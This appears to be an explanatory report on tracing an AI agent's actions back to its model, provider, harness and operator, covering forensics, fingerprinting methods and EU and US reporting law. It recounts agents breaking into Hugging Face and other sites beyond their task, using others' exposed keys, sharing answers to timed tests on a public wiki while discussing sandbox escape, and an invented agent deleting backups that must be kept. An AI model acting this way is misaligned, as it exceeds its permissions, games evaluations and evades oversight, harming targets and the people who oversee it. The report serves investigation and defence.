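# Identifying the Model and Provider Behind an AI Agent's Actions

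## What there is to identify: model, provider, harness and operator

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a large language model choose each step. The model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page, running a command or sending an email. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request. An agent can therefore break into a server or copy a website's entire content without anyone typing the individual commands, and the people who run the server or website may have only their logs as evidence.

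Model identification means using such traces to identify the language model that chose the actions, and then the company that supplied it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a study of intrusions by AI agents, separates the older question of who is behind an attack from the question of what is carrying it out. The second question matters because a single model can drive thousands of unrelated agents, all of which share its faults. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, was traced to OpenAI's agents.

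The *model* is the trained network, in practice a large file of numbers called weights. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model. It can be the *developer*, which trained the model, or a separate *host*, which runs it for others. The *harness* is the software around the model, which gives it tools, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The *operator* is the person or organisation that set the agent running and gave it its task.

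### One action, from instruction to effect

Suppose a spare-parts dealer wants a competitor's prices and tells an agent to copy a wholesaler's entire online catalogue, which the wholesaler's terms forbid.

1. The dealer, who is the operator, types the instruction into the harness. So far nobody else has it.

2. The harness wraps the instruction in a longer request. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions on how the agent should behave), a list of the available tools and the name of the model it wants, and sends everything to the host under the dealer's account key. The host now has the text, the account and the internet address that the request came from.

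3. The host's servers run the model on that text. Out comes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, here "fetch page 1 of the catalogue". Nothing has touched the wholesaler yet. A model cannot run anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, and OpenAI describes the same division of labour in its guide to function calling. The dealer and the host can both read the call.

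4. A computer carries out the call. Usually it is the one running the harness. For web search, page fetching and code execution, though, Anthropic also offers tools that run on its own servers, and then the visitor in the wholesaler's log is a machine of Anthropic's and not the dealer's.

5. The wholesaler's server answers and logs the visit. The test site that Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built for *Whose Agent Are You?* shows how much a log can hold: the internet address, the time, the settings of the encrypted connection and the headers, which are the labels that a browser sends with each request. A script in the page can add clicks, scrolls and keypresses with their timing, which is all that Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, used to tell models apart. The wholesaler gets neither the dealer's instruction nor the system prompt, and gets the model's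 own prose only if the agent types some into a form.

6. The harness returns the page to the model, and the process goes back to step 3 until the model stops asking for tools. The page may not arrive whole. Pasquini and colleagues found harnesses that cut long output short, mask strings that look like passwords, or pass on a summary written by a second model.

Some parties see much more than others. Each new request includes the conversation so far, along with tool results, so the host receives a copy of nearly everything. It may not keep that copy, since OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, lets its customers require hosts that retain nothing. The wholesaler, who has the complaint, sees the least, and an investigation tends to start with what the wholesaler can see.

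### Four depths of answer to "which model?"

The least specific way to identify a model is by its *family*, such as Claude or Qwen3.5. Families contain models of quite different size and ability. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested their method on both families and individual models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, where the final numbers give the size in billions of weights.

The level below the family is the *version*, one particular release or saved state. Developers' own labels are the natural names for versions, but they have to be read carefully. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID stands for one fixed set of weights, and an updated model gets a new ID. Some older names, however, are aliases. An operator who asked for "claude-sonnet-4-5" got the newest dated snapshot of that model at the time, so if a log records only the alias, someone has to check the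 date to determine the version. "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks similar but is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic also warns that the systems around the weights (the request router, the safety classifiers, the sampling logic that picks each word) can change while the ID stays the same, which sometimes changes behaviour slightly. Anyone who compares an agent's behaviour with examples collected months earlier has to allow for these changes.

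The third depth is the *fine-tuned variant*, a model that somebody has trained further for a purpose. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, one of the models in the browsing study, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL that its makers trained further to operate graphical interfaces. An investigator who identifies UI-TARS as Qwen2.5-VL has found the base model but missed the variant. That may be enough when investigating a flaw the variant inherited, but it doesn't help with a flaw the extra training introduced.

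Last comes the *model together with its system prompt*. Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, write an agent as a set of four parts:

A = ⟨M, P, T, O⟩

Here M is the model, P the system instructions, T the tools and O the orchestration, meaning the code that parses the model's output, checks it and retries after errors. T and O make up the harness. P can come from the operator, the harness developer or both. The same M may behave quite differently with another P, so an investigator can identify the exact model version and still miss the cause of the harm if it was a sentence in the prompt.

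### Developer, host and the law's "provider"

Anthropic trains Claude and also serves it from its own systems, where it is both developer and host. Amazon also serves Claude through its cloud service, Bedrock. The two channels label the same weights differently: Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is "anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0" on Bedrock. The distinction between developer and host matters in practice because the developer can correct the weights, but whoever ran the servers initially holds the records of who sent which request.

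Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines these roles differently. A "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For a model, that is normally the developer. A company that only runs someone else's model under that developer's name doesn't fit the definition, although people commonly call it a provider, as does OpenRouter's documentation. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model is a "downstream provider". The party using the system is a "deployer", the closest term to "operator" as used here, except that it excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also uses the term "operator", but more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Someone who uses engineers' terms in a letter to a regulator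 could therefore easily name the wrong party.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models counts offering a model through an API (a connection through which programs send requests to a model), a download or a cloud service as placing it on the market. It adds that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on this reading most people who alter a model do not legally become its provider.

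### Why one agent does not mean one model

Identification is regularly complicated by agents that use more than one model, models that run on more than one host, and hosts with misleading labels.

When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter by default picks one for each request, at random but weighted by price, speed and reliability, and tries another if the first fails. It keeps a conversation with the same host only while that host still has the earlier text in its cache, so one agent's work in a single afternoon can leave records at more than one company. The hosts may also run different versions of the model. Many of them *quantise* models whose weights are public, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and this can make the model perform worse.

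Resellers are less transparent. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not offer it, using the reseller's own account and without disclosing where the requests go. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, 15 of them run by anonymous individuals. They tested 24 models sold by three of the services. Eleven failed a check of whether the advertised model was answering, and three more deviated substantially from the original. They stress that such a check supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. An operator who uses a reseller may therefore sincerely tell an investigator the wrong model. Even if the model is genuine, the investigator can use the developer's records to trace requests only as far as the reseller's account.

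The model can also change in the middle of a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which of several models should answer, based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, with smaller models taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. Several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, for example one that looks like the development of an exploit. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that an operator can have another Claude model take over automatically when this happens. The switch can come halfway through an answer, and later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. An agent attempting an intrusion would make the kind of requests that trigger this switch.

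The API's response names the model that answered, so the harness and Anthropic both have a record of the switch, but the owner of the target does not. Even people who have the logs can miss it. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, sent flagged prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the change in a separate log event, which evaluators had to search for to find out which model had done which task.

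Some agents use several models by design. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, describe chains in which one model's output becomes the next one's input, and teams in which another component rewrites a model's text, removing stylistic habits that might have identified the model. An accurate finding for such an agent lists each model and its role.

A trace may be distinctive because of the harness rather than the model, which is easy to overlook. Kang and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, in three different harnesses, and their classifier told the three apart without error, so the differences it detected cannot have come from the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues held the harness fixed and varied the model, and concluded that the patterns they had learned were specific to the combination of model and harness.

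### What open weights change

A model has *open weights* when anyone may download, run and alter it without the developer's knowledge. In the catalogue example, steps 2 and 3 then take place on the dealer's own hardware. No outside host has the text, no account exists, and the developer could not answer an investigator's questions even if willing. The only evidence left is the trace at the target and whatever an investigator can recover from the dealer's machine. Fine-tuning the model, or distilling it (training a new model to imitate its output), makes the original model even harder to identify.

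However, investigators can also download the same weights, run them in any harness and collect as many examples of the model's behaviour as they want, with no danger that the developer will withdraw the version they need.

### The vocabulary of identification methods

Identification is *active* when the investigator chooses what to ask and *passive* when the investigator only observes. A bank might suspect that its new chatbot runs on a cheaper model than the one named in the contract. To test this actively, it can send the chatbot twenty prepared questions and compare the replies with those of known models. If the seller has since shut the chatbot down and the bank has last month's transcripts, it can use only the questions that customers happened to ask. Bhardwaj and Mishra call active identification static and passive identification dynamic.

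*Blind* identification works from the effects of an agent's tool calls, without the text that the model wrote to its harness. The wholesaler's identification is blind because it has only its server log. Pasquini and colleagues point out that controlling the questions is separate from seeing the answers, so identification can be both passive and blind, as the wholesaler's is, or passive but not blind, like the bank's work on old transcripts. They also class their own decoy services, fake systems that attract intruders and record them, as passive and blind, since the defender never questions the model. However, the defender designs everything the agent encounters, which makes this method much stronger than reading a log afterwards.

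A *closed-set* method assumes that the true model is on its list of candidates. If the list is A, B and C and the agent ran on D, the method will still return A, B or C, possibly with high confidence. An *open-set* method can return "none of these". The literature uses "open-set" inconsistently. Lugoloobi and colleagues use it to mean the ability to flag an unknown model. Pasquini and colleagues use it for a text classifier that can add new models without retraining but still assigns each trace to the nearest model it already knows.

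*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which a method's first choice is the right model. If a method ranks the candidates for 200 recorded sessions and puts the true model first in 150 of them, its top-1 accuracy is 75 percent. Sessions in which the true model came second count as errors. A score of 75 percent is much more impressive with fifty candidates than with two. The 90 percent that Pasquini and colleagues report is for 15 candidates, where guessing would be right about one time in fifteen. In a closed-set test the true model is always on the list, so top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how often the method would name the wrong model when the true one is missing.

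## Deciding whether the model needs to be known

Identifying a model takes time and can produce a wrong answer, so an investigator should first check whether the answer would change what they do. One way is to list the models that could plausibly have driven the agent and write next to each one what the investigator would do if it were the right one. If the action is the same for every model, the identification can wait and may never be needed.

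The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved both kinds of decision. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agent broke in on 11 July, Hugging Face shut it out two days later, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, still without knowing its source. Shutting out the intruder, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials are the right steps whichever model is responsible. Preventing the same models from trying again elsewhere did depend on identifying them, because only OpenAI could stop them.

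The test can also give different results for different people. A victim who has fixed the vulnerability may no longer need to know which model was involved, while a regulator looking at the same logs may need to know in order to decide whether many other companies are at risk.

### Four places where the fault can lie

In an invented case, a chain of dental clinics uses an agent to look after its servers. When a disk fills up, the agent makes room by deleting the oldest backups, which hold patient records that the clinics must keep by law. The agent runs on Heron 3.2, a model version that 400 companies deploy. The fault could lie in any of four places.

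| Place | What went wrong at the clinics | Who can fix it | What the fix requires someone to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training left Heron 3.2 with a habit of deleting backups when space runs out | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the version; a host can stop serving it | The exact version, and the variant if someone has fine-tuned it |
| Safeguards or settings | A filter that normally stops destructive commands was off | Whoever controls the setting, usually the host; with open weights, the operator | The host and the settings in force that night, as well as the version |
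| Harness | The harness carries out deletions without asking a person | The maker of the harness, or the operator who configured it | The harness and its release |
| Operator's instructions | The prompt told the agent to keep the disk below 80 percent full at any cost | The operator | The operator only |

Faults often combine, and the clinics may well have had a careless model in a permissive harness. They can separate the two by recreating the full disk on a test machine and changing one part at a time. If Heron 3.1 leaves the backups alone under the same prompt and harness, that points to version 3.2. If every model deletes them, the prompt or the harness is more likely at fault, and the clinics can fix either one themselves.

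Now suppose that the fault is in Heron 3.2, and that each of the 400 deployers has a one percent chance per month of losing backups this way. That comes to about 48 losses a year. The clinics can add "never delete backups" to their own prompt, but this leaves the other 399 companies exposed, and none of them has any reason to connect its loss with anyone else's. If the developer withdraws version 3.2, the losses stop for everyone who gets the model from a host. If 60 of the 400 run downloaded copies, those 60 will still have about seven losses a year between them until they switch.

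Knowing only the family would not be enough here. Moving everyone back to version 3.1 helps only if 3.1 lacks the habit, and withdrawing all Heron models would also remove versions that work.

How sure does the developer have to be before it acts? Say that withdrawal costs each deployer one day of work, 400 days in total, and that each loss of backups costs 30. Leaving a flawed version in service for a year then costs 48 × 30 = 1,440 days. If *p* is the probability that the fault lies in the version, withdrawal is the cheaper choice when

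*p* × 1,440 > 400

which means when *p* is above roughly 28 percent. A developer that already puts *p* at 50 percent should not wait for more evidence unless the evidence could plausibly bring the figure below 28. If *p* stands at 10 percent, on the other hand, a good identification could reverse the decision. Real harms are harder to price than this, but the required confidence still depends on what each mistake would cost.

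The safeguards row is the easiest to get wrong, because a correct version name can be misleading. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. It had been testing both with reduced refusals on cyberattacks, without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in the public service, and with the usual monitoring off. The public service ran GPT-5.6 Sol under different conditions, so a company using it there needed to know about the test conditions as well as the model's name to judge its own risk.

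### Repairing a version for everyone

The best reason to identify a model is that its provider may be able to repair it for all its users at once. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI says it changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem quickly, and on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users did not have to do anything or know which version they had been talking to.

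OpenAI was both developer and host in this case, so it needed nobody's cooperation, and it knew what it had just changed. An outside investigator who finds a flaw in a model that several hosts serve has to identify the right version and then contact every host. Fixed model IDs complicate the repair, because an operator who requested the flawed snapshot keeps getting it until the provider retires it. Retiring it can also destroy evidence, so the provider should keep a copy in case investigators later want to run it again and compare its behaviour with the logs.

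### Finding out where a dangerous capability came from

The other strong reason to identify the model arises when an agent does something that few people thought a freely available system could do, such as finding an unknown software flaw and using it to cross several networks. Authorities then need to know how the operator got the model, because each of the four main possibilities calls for a different response.

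The operator may have used an ordinary hosted model and defeated its safeguards, for example by disguising an attack as a classroom exercise. This is the most manageable of the four possibilities. The host can close the account and fix the safeguards, and police can ask the host for the account's records. Authorities would also want other hosts to check whether the same method works on their models.

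An unreleased model points to its developer, or to one of the few outsiders with early access. Authorities would then question that company about who was running the model, under what supervision, and whether it had reached other systems. They can also press the developer to contain the model, which it can do quickly because it has no customers to cut off. OpenAI locked down its research model in 2026. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker. After OpenAI confirmed its role, 15 states demanded explanations from it (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

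If the weights were stolen, closing accounts does not stop the agent, because the thief runs the model on other hardware. Investigators have to treat the case as a theft and find out how the weights got out, who has copies, and which data centre is running them. The developer still matters because it knows the model's abilities and weaknesses best, and because it needs to fix the leak before the next version is stolen too.

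If the weights were open from the start, there is no leak to close and a very large number of possible operators, so the sensible response is mostly defensive. Authorities can warn likely targets and get software makers to patch the kinds of flaw that the model can find. They can also ask the developer what it plans to release next, since it no longer controls the models it has already released.

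Behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish these possibilities. A stolen copy of a hosted model has the same weights as the original, so the two can leave the same traces at a target. Investigators need the provider's records or other evidence of the model's origin to tell them apart.

### Legal powers and reporting duties

As of late 2026, the European Commission has the clearest power to have a model withdrawn. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

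The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply with its request. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Recalls are likely to be rare. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate. The Commission also cannot use its recall power until someone has identified the model and its provider.

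Reporting duties depend on identification in a more direct way. The European Union's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that most of the relevant providers have signed, turns this into deadlines:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
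- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, whenever the harm occurred. A provider that never learns of its model's role doesn't have to report it, so an outsider who brings it a credible identification may trigger the deadlines. The signatory need only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Its first report has to name the model, which the Code takes to mean the relevant version or versions, and describe the material that shows its involvement. It can report the root cause later, up to 60 days after the incident is resolved. This order suits an investigator, who may well know which version was involved weeks before knowing whether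 the weights or a missing safeguard caused the harm.

These rules are hard to apply to unreleased models because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 55 is therefore easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the unreleased model that OpenAI also named in July. The European Commission partly closes this gap by applying its rules to certain internal uses, such as those that affect people's rights in the EU.

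The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers internal use more explicitly. It gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" with a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

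However, an incident must involve a death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, with no known injuries, would probably count only under the provision on deception, if at all. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, so whether a developer has to report can depend on whether the fault was in the model or the harness. Nobody can yet judge from public figures how the reporting duty works, because the state's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section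 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it borrows key definitions from California but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. A "reasonable belief" is enough to start the 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a developer may have to report a probable match before anyone has confirmed it. The governor's signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says the developer's report may describe the limits of what it knows if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, a common difficulty with open weights.

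Neither state law contains a power to recall a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would create a federal one. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large provider to suspend one account, cut off all users or shut down the model. To choose the right order, the Secretary would have to know whether the problem was an account's operator or a flaw in the model. The provider would have to preserve the weights and usage data and, as far as practicable, notify the model's users. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

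The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists this as one of the bill's limits, because the July intrusion began as a test. The exclusion might not apply to OpenAI, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are hard to describe that way. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the intrusion falls under that term.

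State prosecutors have meanwhile used older laws, for which the company's name matters more than the model version. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its law on unfair business practices (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). The state also calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes to its practices and take the profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into what she called an apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. The investigation covers OpenAI and other companies that she declined to name (Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible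 Rogue Agents*, 2026).

### When finding the operator is enough

Many investigations don't need to identify the model. If an agent copied a wholesaler's catalogue, the wholesaler wants the copying to stop and perhaps wants compensation, and for both it needs to find the dealer who instructed the agent. If a provider closes the account of a fraudster who uses an agent to write to pensioners, the fraudster can switch to another model the same afternoon. When the operator intended the harm and many available models could have done what the agent did, an investigator should spend the time tracing the operator through payment records and internet addresses.

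Even the Hugging Face case supports this view to some extent. OpenAI was the developer, host and operator, so an investigator who traced the operator by any route would have reached the same company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* goes further and argues that whoever removes known safety measures is responsible for what follows. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't determine what needs to be fixed. If GPT-5.6 Sol tends to attack systems outside its task and only the public safeguards keep it from doing so, its other users have an interest in knowing.

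The objection about open weights is also partly right, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. An Article 93 request could stop official downloads and a developer's own hosted service, and the proposed American shutdown orders would apply only to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A private copy on an operator's own machine would keep running. Identifying the model is still somewhat useful, because hosts can drop it and the 60 companies with downloaded copies of Heron would presumably switch if someone warned them.

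The case for looking only for the operator is weakest when the operator meant no harm. The dental clinics know who set their agent running, but knowing this doesn't help the other 399 companies. Looking only for the operator also helps little when the operator is hidden and the agent ran on a hosted model. The host may then be the only party with an account name or a payment record, and the investigator has to work out whose model it was to know which company to ask.

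## Reading network traces and files the agent leaves behind

An agent leaves traces in the target's server logs and edit histories, and attackers occasionally leave the agent's own files where others can read them. This evidence sometimes includes the provider's name. Most of it describes machines and accounts, so it leads to a provider, host or operator much more often than to a model.

Investigators should copy everything first. They can then check each request's source address, the company that holds it, any sign of a provider's fetch tool, and any model service that an affected machine contacted. Access keys and configuration files come last because few cases have them, but these items are the most likely to contain a model's name.

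### Copying the evidence before it disappears

Many servers overwrite their logs after a few weeks, and the owner's clean-up can destroy evidence sooner. The first job is to copy the raw logs, compute a hash of each copy (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and store everything away from the affected machine. The copies should keep details that look useless at first, such as the source port and the error in the server's clock. The source port is a number that accompanies the address on each connection. Hundreds of customers may share one address, and their internet company may need the port to tell them apart. The clock error matters because cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. If the clock runs ten minutes fast, the cloud company may look up the wrong customer.

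Some evidence can survive deletion. In May and June 2026, AI agents wrote thousands of messages to one another on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers, and its moderators deleted many of the pages. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) reconstructs most of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A few could not be recovered because DSEwiki reliably keeps only edits longer than 64 characters.

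### Source addresses and the companies that hold them

The IP address in a log belongs to the last machine that handled the request before it reached the target. Public registries show which company holds that address. If it is a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, the customer renting the machine could be an AI provider, a bank or an individual student, and usually only the cloud company knows which.

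Agents can also put other machines between themselves and the target. Tor, for example, relays traffic through several volunteers' computers, so the target receives only the address of the last one. The agents on the German wiki used addresses from Tor, Amazon's cloud and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found agents routing requests through third-party web services, which left gaps in the evidence. The address in the target's log then belongs to an innocent service. That service may have its own log with the previous address in the chain, but the investigator has to request it before that log expires too.

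Even a correctly traced address doesn't reveal the model, because a harness on a rented machine can call any model on any host.

### Traffic from a provider's own tools

Some AI companies fetch web pages from their own servers and publish the addresses they use. A match with one of these lists is much better evidence than a cloud address. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* links to two lists, one for ChatGPT's connections to outside services and one for Codex cloud, its hosted coding agent. OpenAI warns that a match identifies traffic from a network it operates, "not a specific user or workspace".

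OpenAI also has a fetch tool called ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI says may visit a web page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question but does not crawl the web automatically. If a request comes from one of this tool's addresses, OpenAI's systems fetched the page. The person behind the request may have nothing to do with the agent under investigation, and could be, for example, a journalist who pasted the link into ChatGPT. The address would also be the same for every model that can use the tool.

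The lists change, so an investigator should save a copy from as close as possible to the day of the activity. They can also be incomplete. In *unpublished IP addresses*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, msandersfresha reported seven addresses that were connecting to a chat app but were missing from a list last updated on 24 June 2026. So although a match is good evidence that OpenAI's network was involved, the lack of one is only weak evidence that it was not. Some agents now send cryptographically signed web requests, which do not depend on such lists.

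### Calls to a model service

Sometimes the investigator can examine the machine that ran the harness, because the attacker installed it on the victim's computer or because police have seized the attacker's. Unless the model runs on the same machine, the harness has to contact a model service before each step, and the network log shows which one. Connections to api.anthropic.com or api.openai.com point to a host, but openrouter.ai is an intermediary, so connections to it don't show which host ran the model. If the machine made no such connections but holds a large file of model weights and a program for running them, the model probably ran on it.

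The log normally shows the name of the service but not the model, because encryption hides the contents of the request. Ordinary use of AI can also mislead. In an office where a hundred people keep ChatGPT open all day, one more connection to OpenAI is weak evidence, but it is much stronger if it comes from a database server that has never contacted an AI service before. Timing also helps. If the server contacts the model service, runs one of the intruder's commands two seconds later, and repeats this dozens of times in a row, the service is very likely driving the intrusion, though it may be a reseller that hides the real host.

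### Keys and prompts inside malware

Some malware asks a language model for commands or code after it has reached the victim's computer. To use a hosted model, it needs an access key, and some providers' keys have a recognisable format. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for text typical of Anthropic's and OpenAI's keys in a year of files from VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. Its report, *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025), describes finding more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all of the files were harmless, so a key in a program is not by itself a sign of malice.

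Searching for keys and prompts also led them to MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. It called a web address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. Few files reveal a provider, a model and a rough date, as this one does, but "GPT-4" covers several snapshots, so the name doesn't identify the exact version.

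SentinelLABS also describes LameHug, which contained 284 keys for Hugging Face's hosting service and requested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. An investigator can trace the host from the keys and the developer, here a different company, from the model name.

A key belongs to an account, but the account's owner may be another victim. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports a finding by Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, that agents had searched the web for exposed keys and used them to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. Somebody had left one of the keys on a code-sharing page, and another user's key ended up in a public log on a Vanderbilt University statistics page. An investigator who assumed that a key's owner was the operator would have accused someone who had only been careless. These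 keys opened a data service, not a model, but the same mistake is possible with model keys.

Investigators who find a key should give it to the company that issued it, along with the times when the malware was active, rather than try it themselves. Trying the key may be illegal, and it adds the investigators' own requests to the account's records.

### Files that the attacker exposed

Attackers also sometimes expose files on their own servers by mistake. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used such files to identify the model in one campaign as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent. A victim's logs would seldom contain either name.

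Such files are valuable because a harness's settings usually contain both the model's name and the address of a model service. The company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its DeepSeek models, so the name identifies the developer but doesn't show whether the model ran on DeepSeek's servers, another host's or the attacker's own hardware. The service address may show which. Nous Research makes a harness called Hermes Agent and also publishes a family of models called Hermes, so someone who found only the word "Hermes" could mistake the harness for the model.

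A settings file shows what the operator configured at some point, which may not be what ran during the attack, and it can list several models. A session log is better evidence because it connects a model with particular actions. Suppose an exposed session log records the agent sending a command at 02:14:07, the victim's log records the same command arriving a second later, and forty more pairs match. The session log then almost certainly belongs to the attack. The attacker could have changed the model's name in it afterwards, but that is unlikely if they didn't expect anyone to find the server.

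### The German wiki, May to July 2026

The messages on DSEwiki are the best public example of identifying a provider from this kind of evidence. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Von Arx and colleagues searched the open web for other agents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked the model Kimi K3 to suggest kinds of websites where such agents might be able to leave messages, and its suggestions included early wikis. The researchers published their findings on 4 September 2026.

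The researchers found about 18,000 posts. Other counts differ because people counted different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives 18,000 as the total for all the sites the researchers examined, with roughly 17,000 of those posts on DSEwiki, and says Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous ten years, so the agents' posts were easy to separate from everyone else's. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names.

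The agents were working through timed sets of questions that required them to look up facts online, and they used the wiki to share answers. The main dates are these:

- 11 May: the first attempt to edit a public wiki that the researchers could find
- 24 May: the first successful post on DSEwiki
- 16 June: the start of a surge, with about 13,000 edits in a week
- 21 June: the first visit to the wiki from addresses related to OpenAI
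- 22 June: the agents abruptly stop
- 26 June: visits from 33 addresses related to OpenAI
- 1 and 2 July: the last edits

Outsiders would not normally know who had visited a website. DSEwiki, however, publishes its visitors' addresses, and the researchers warn their readers about this.

The evidence for OpenAI's involvement came in several pieces, each of which has another possible explanation.

| Evidence | What it shows alone | Another explanation |
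|---|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher | The writers claimed a connection with OpenAI | Anyone can type a name, and a model can be wrong about who made it |
| Edits came from Microsoft Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Machines in that cloud sent the edits | OpenAI uses Azure, but so do a great many other companies |
| Requests came from addresses that OpenAI lists for its fetch tool | OpenAI's systems fetched the pages | A ChatGPT customer may have asked for them |
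| Thousands of posts concerned the same kind of timed questions | The agents were doing the same test or training exercise | Any developer could have set it |
| 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited on 26 June | Someone at OpenAI very probably knew about the wiki by then | Staff may have been looking at another company's agents |
| The posts stopped after 22 June | Something ended the activity | The exercise may simply have finished |

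The gap in late June was not a matter of chance. The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days. If every day had independently had that same chance of a post, eight silent days in a row, from 23 to 30 June, would have had a probability of

(4/30)⁸ ≈ 1 in 10 million

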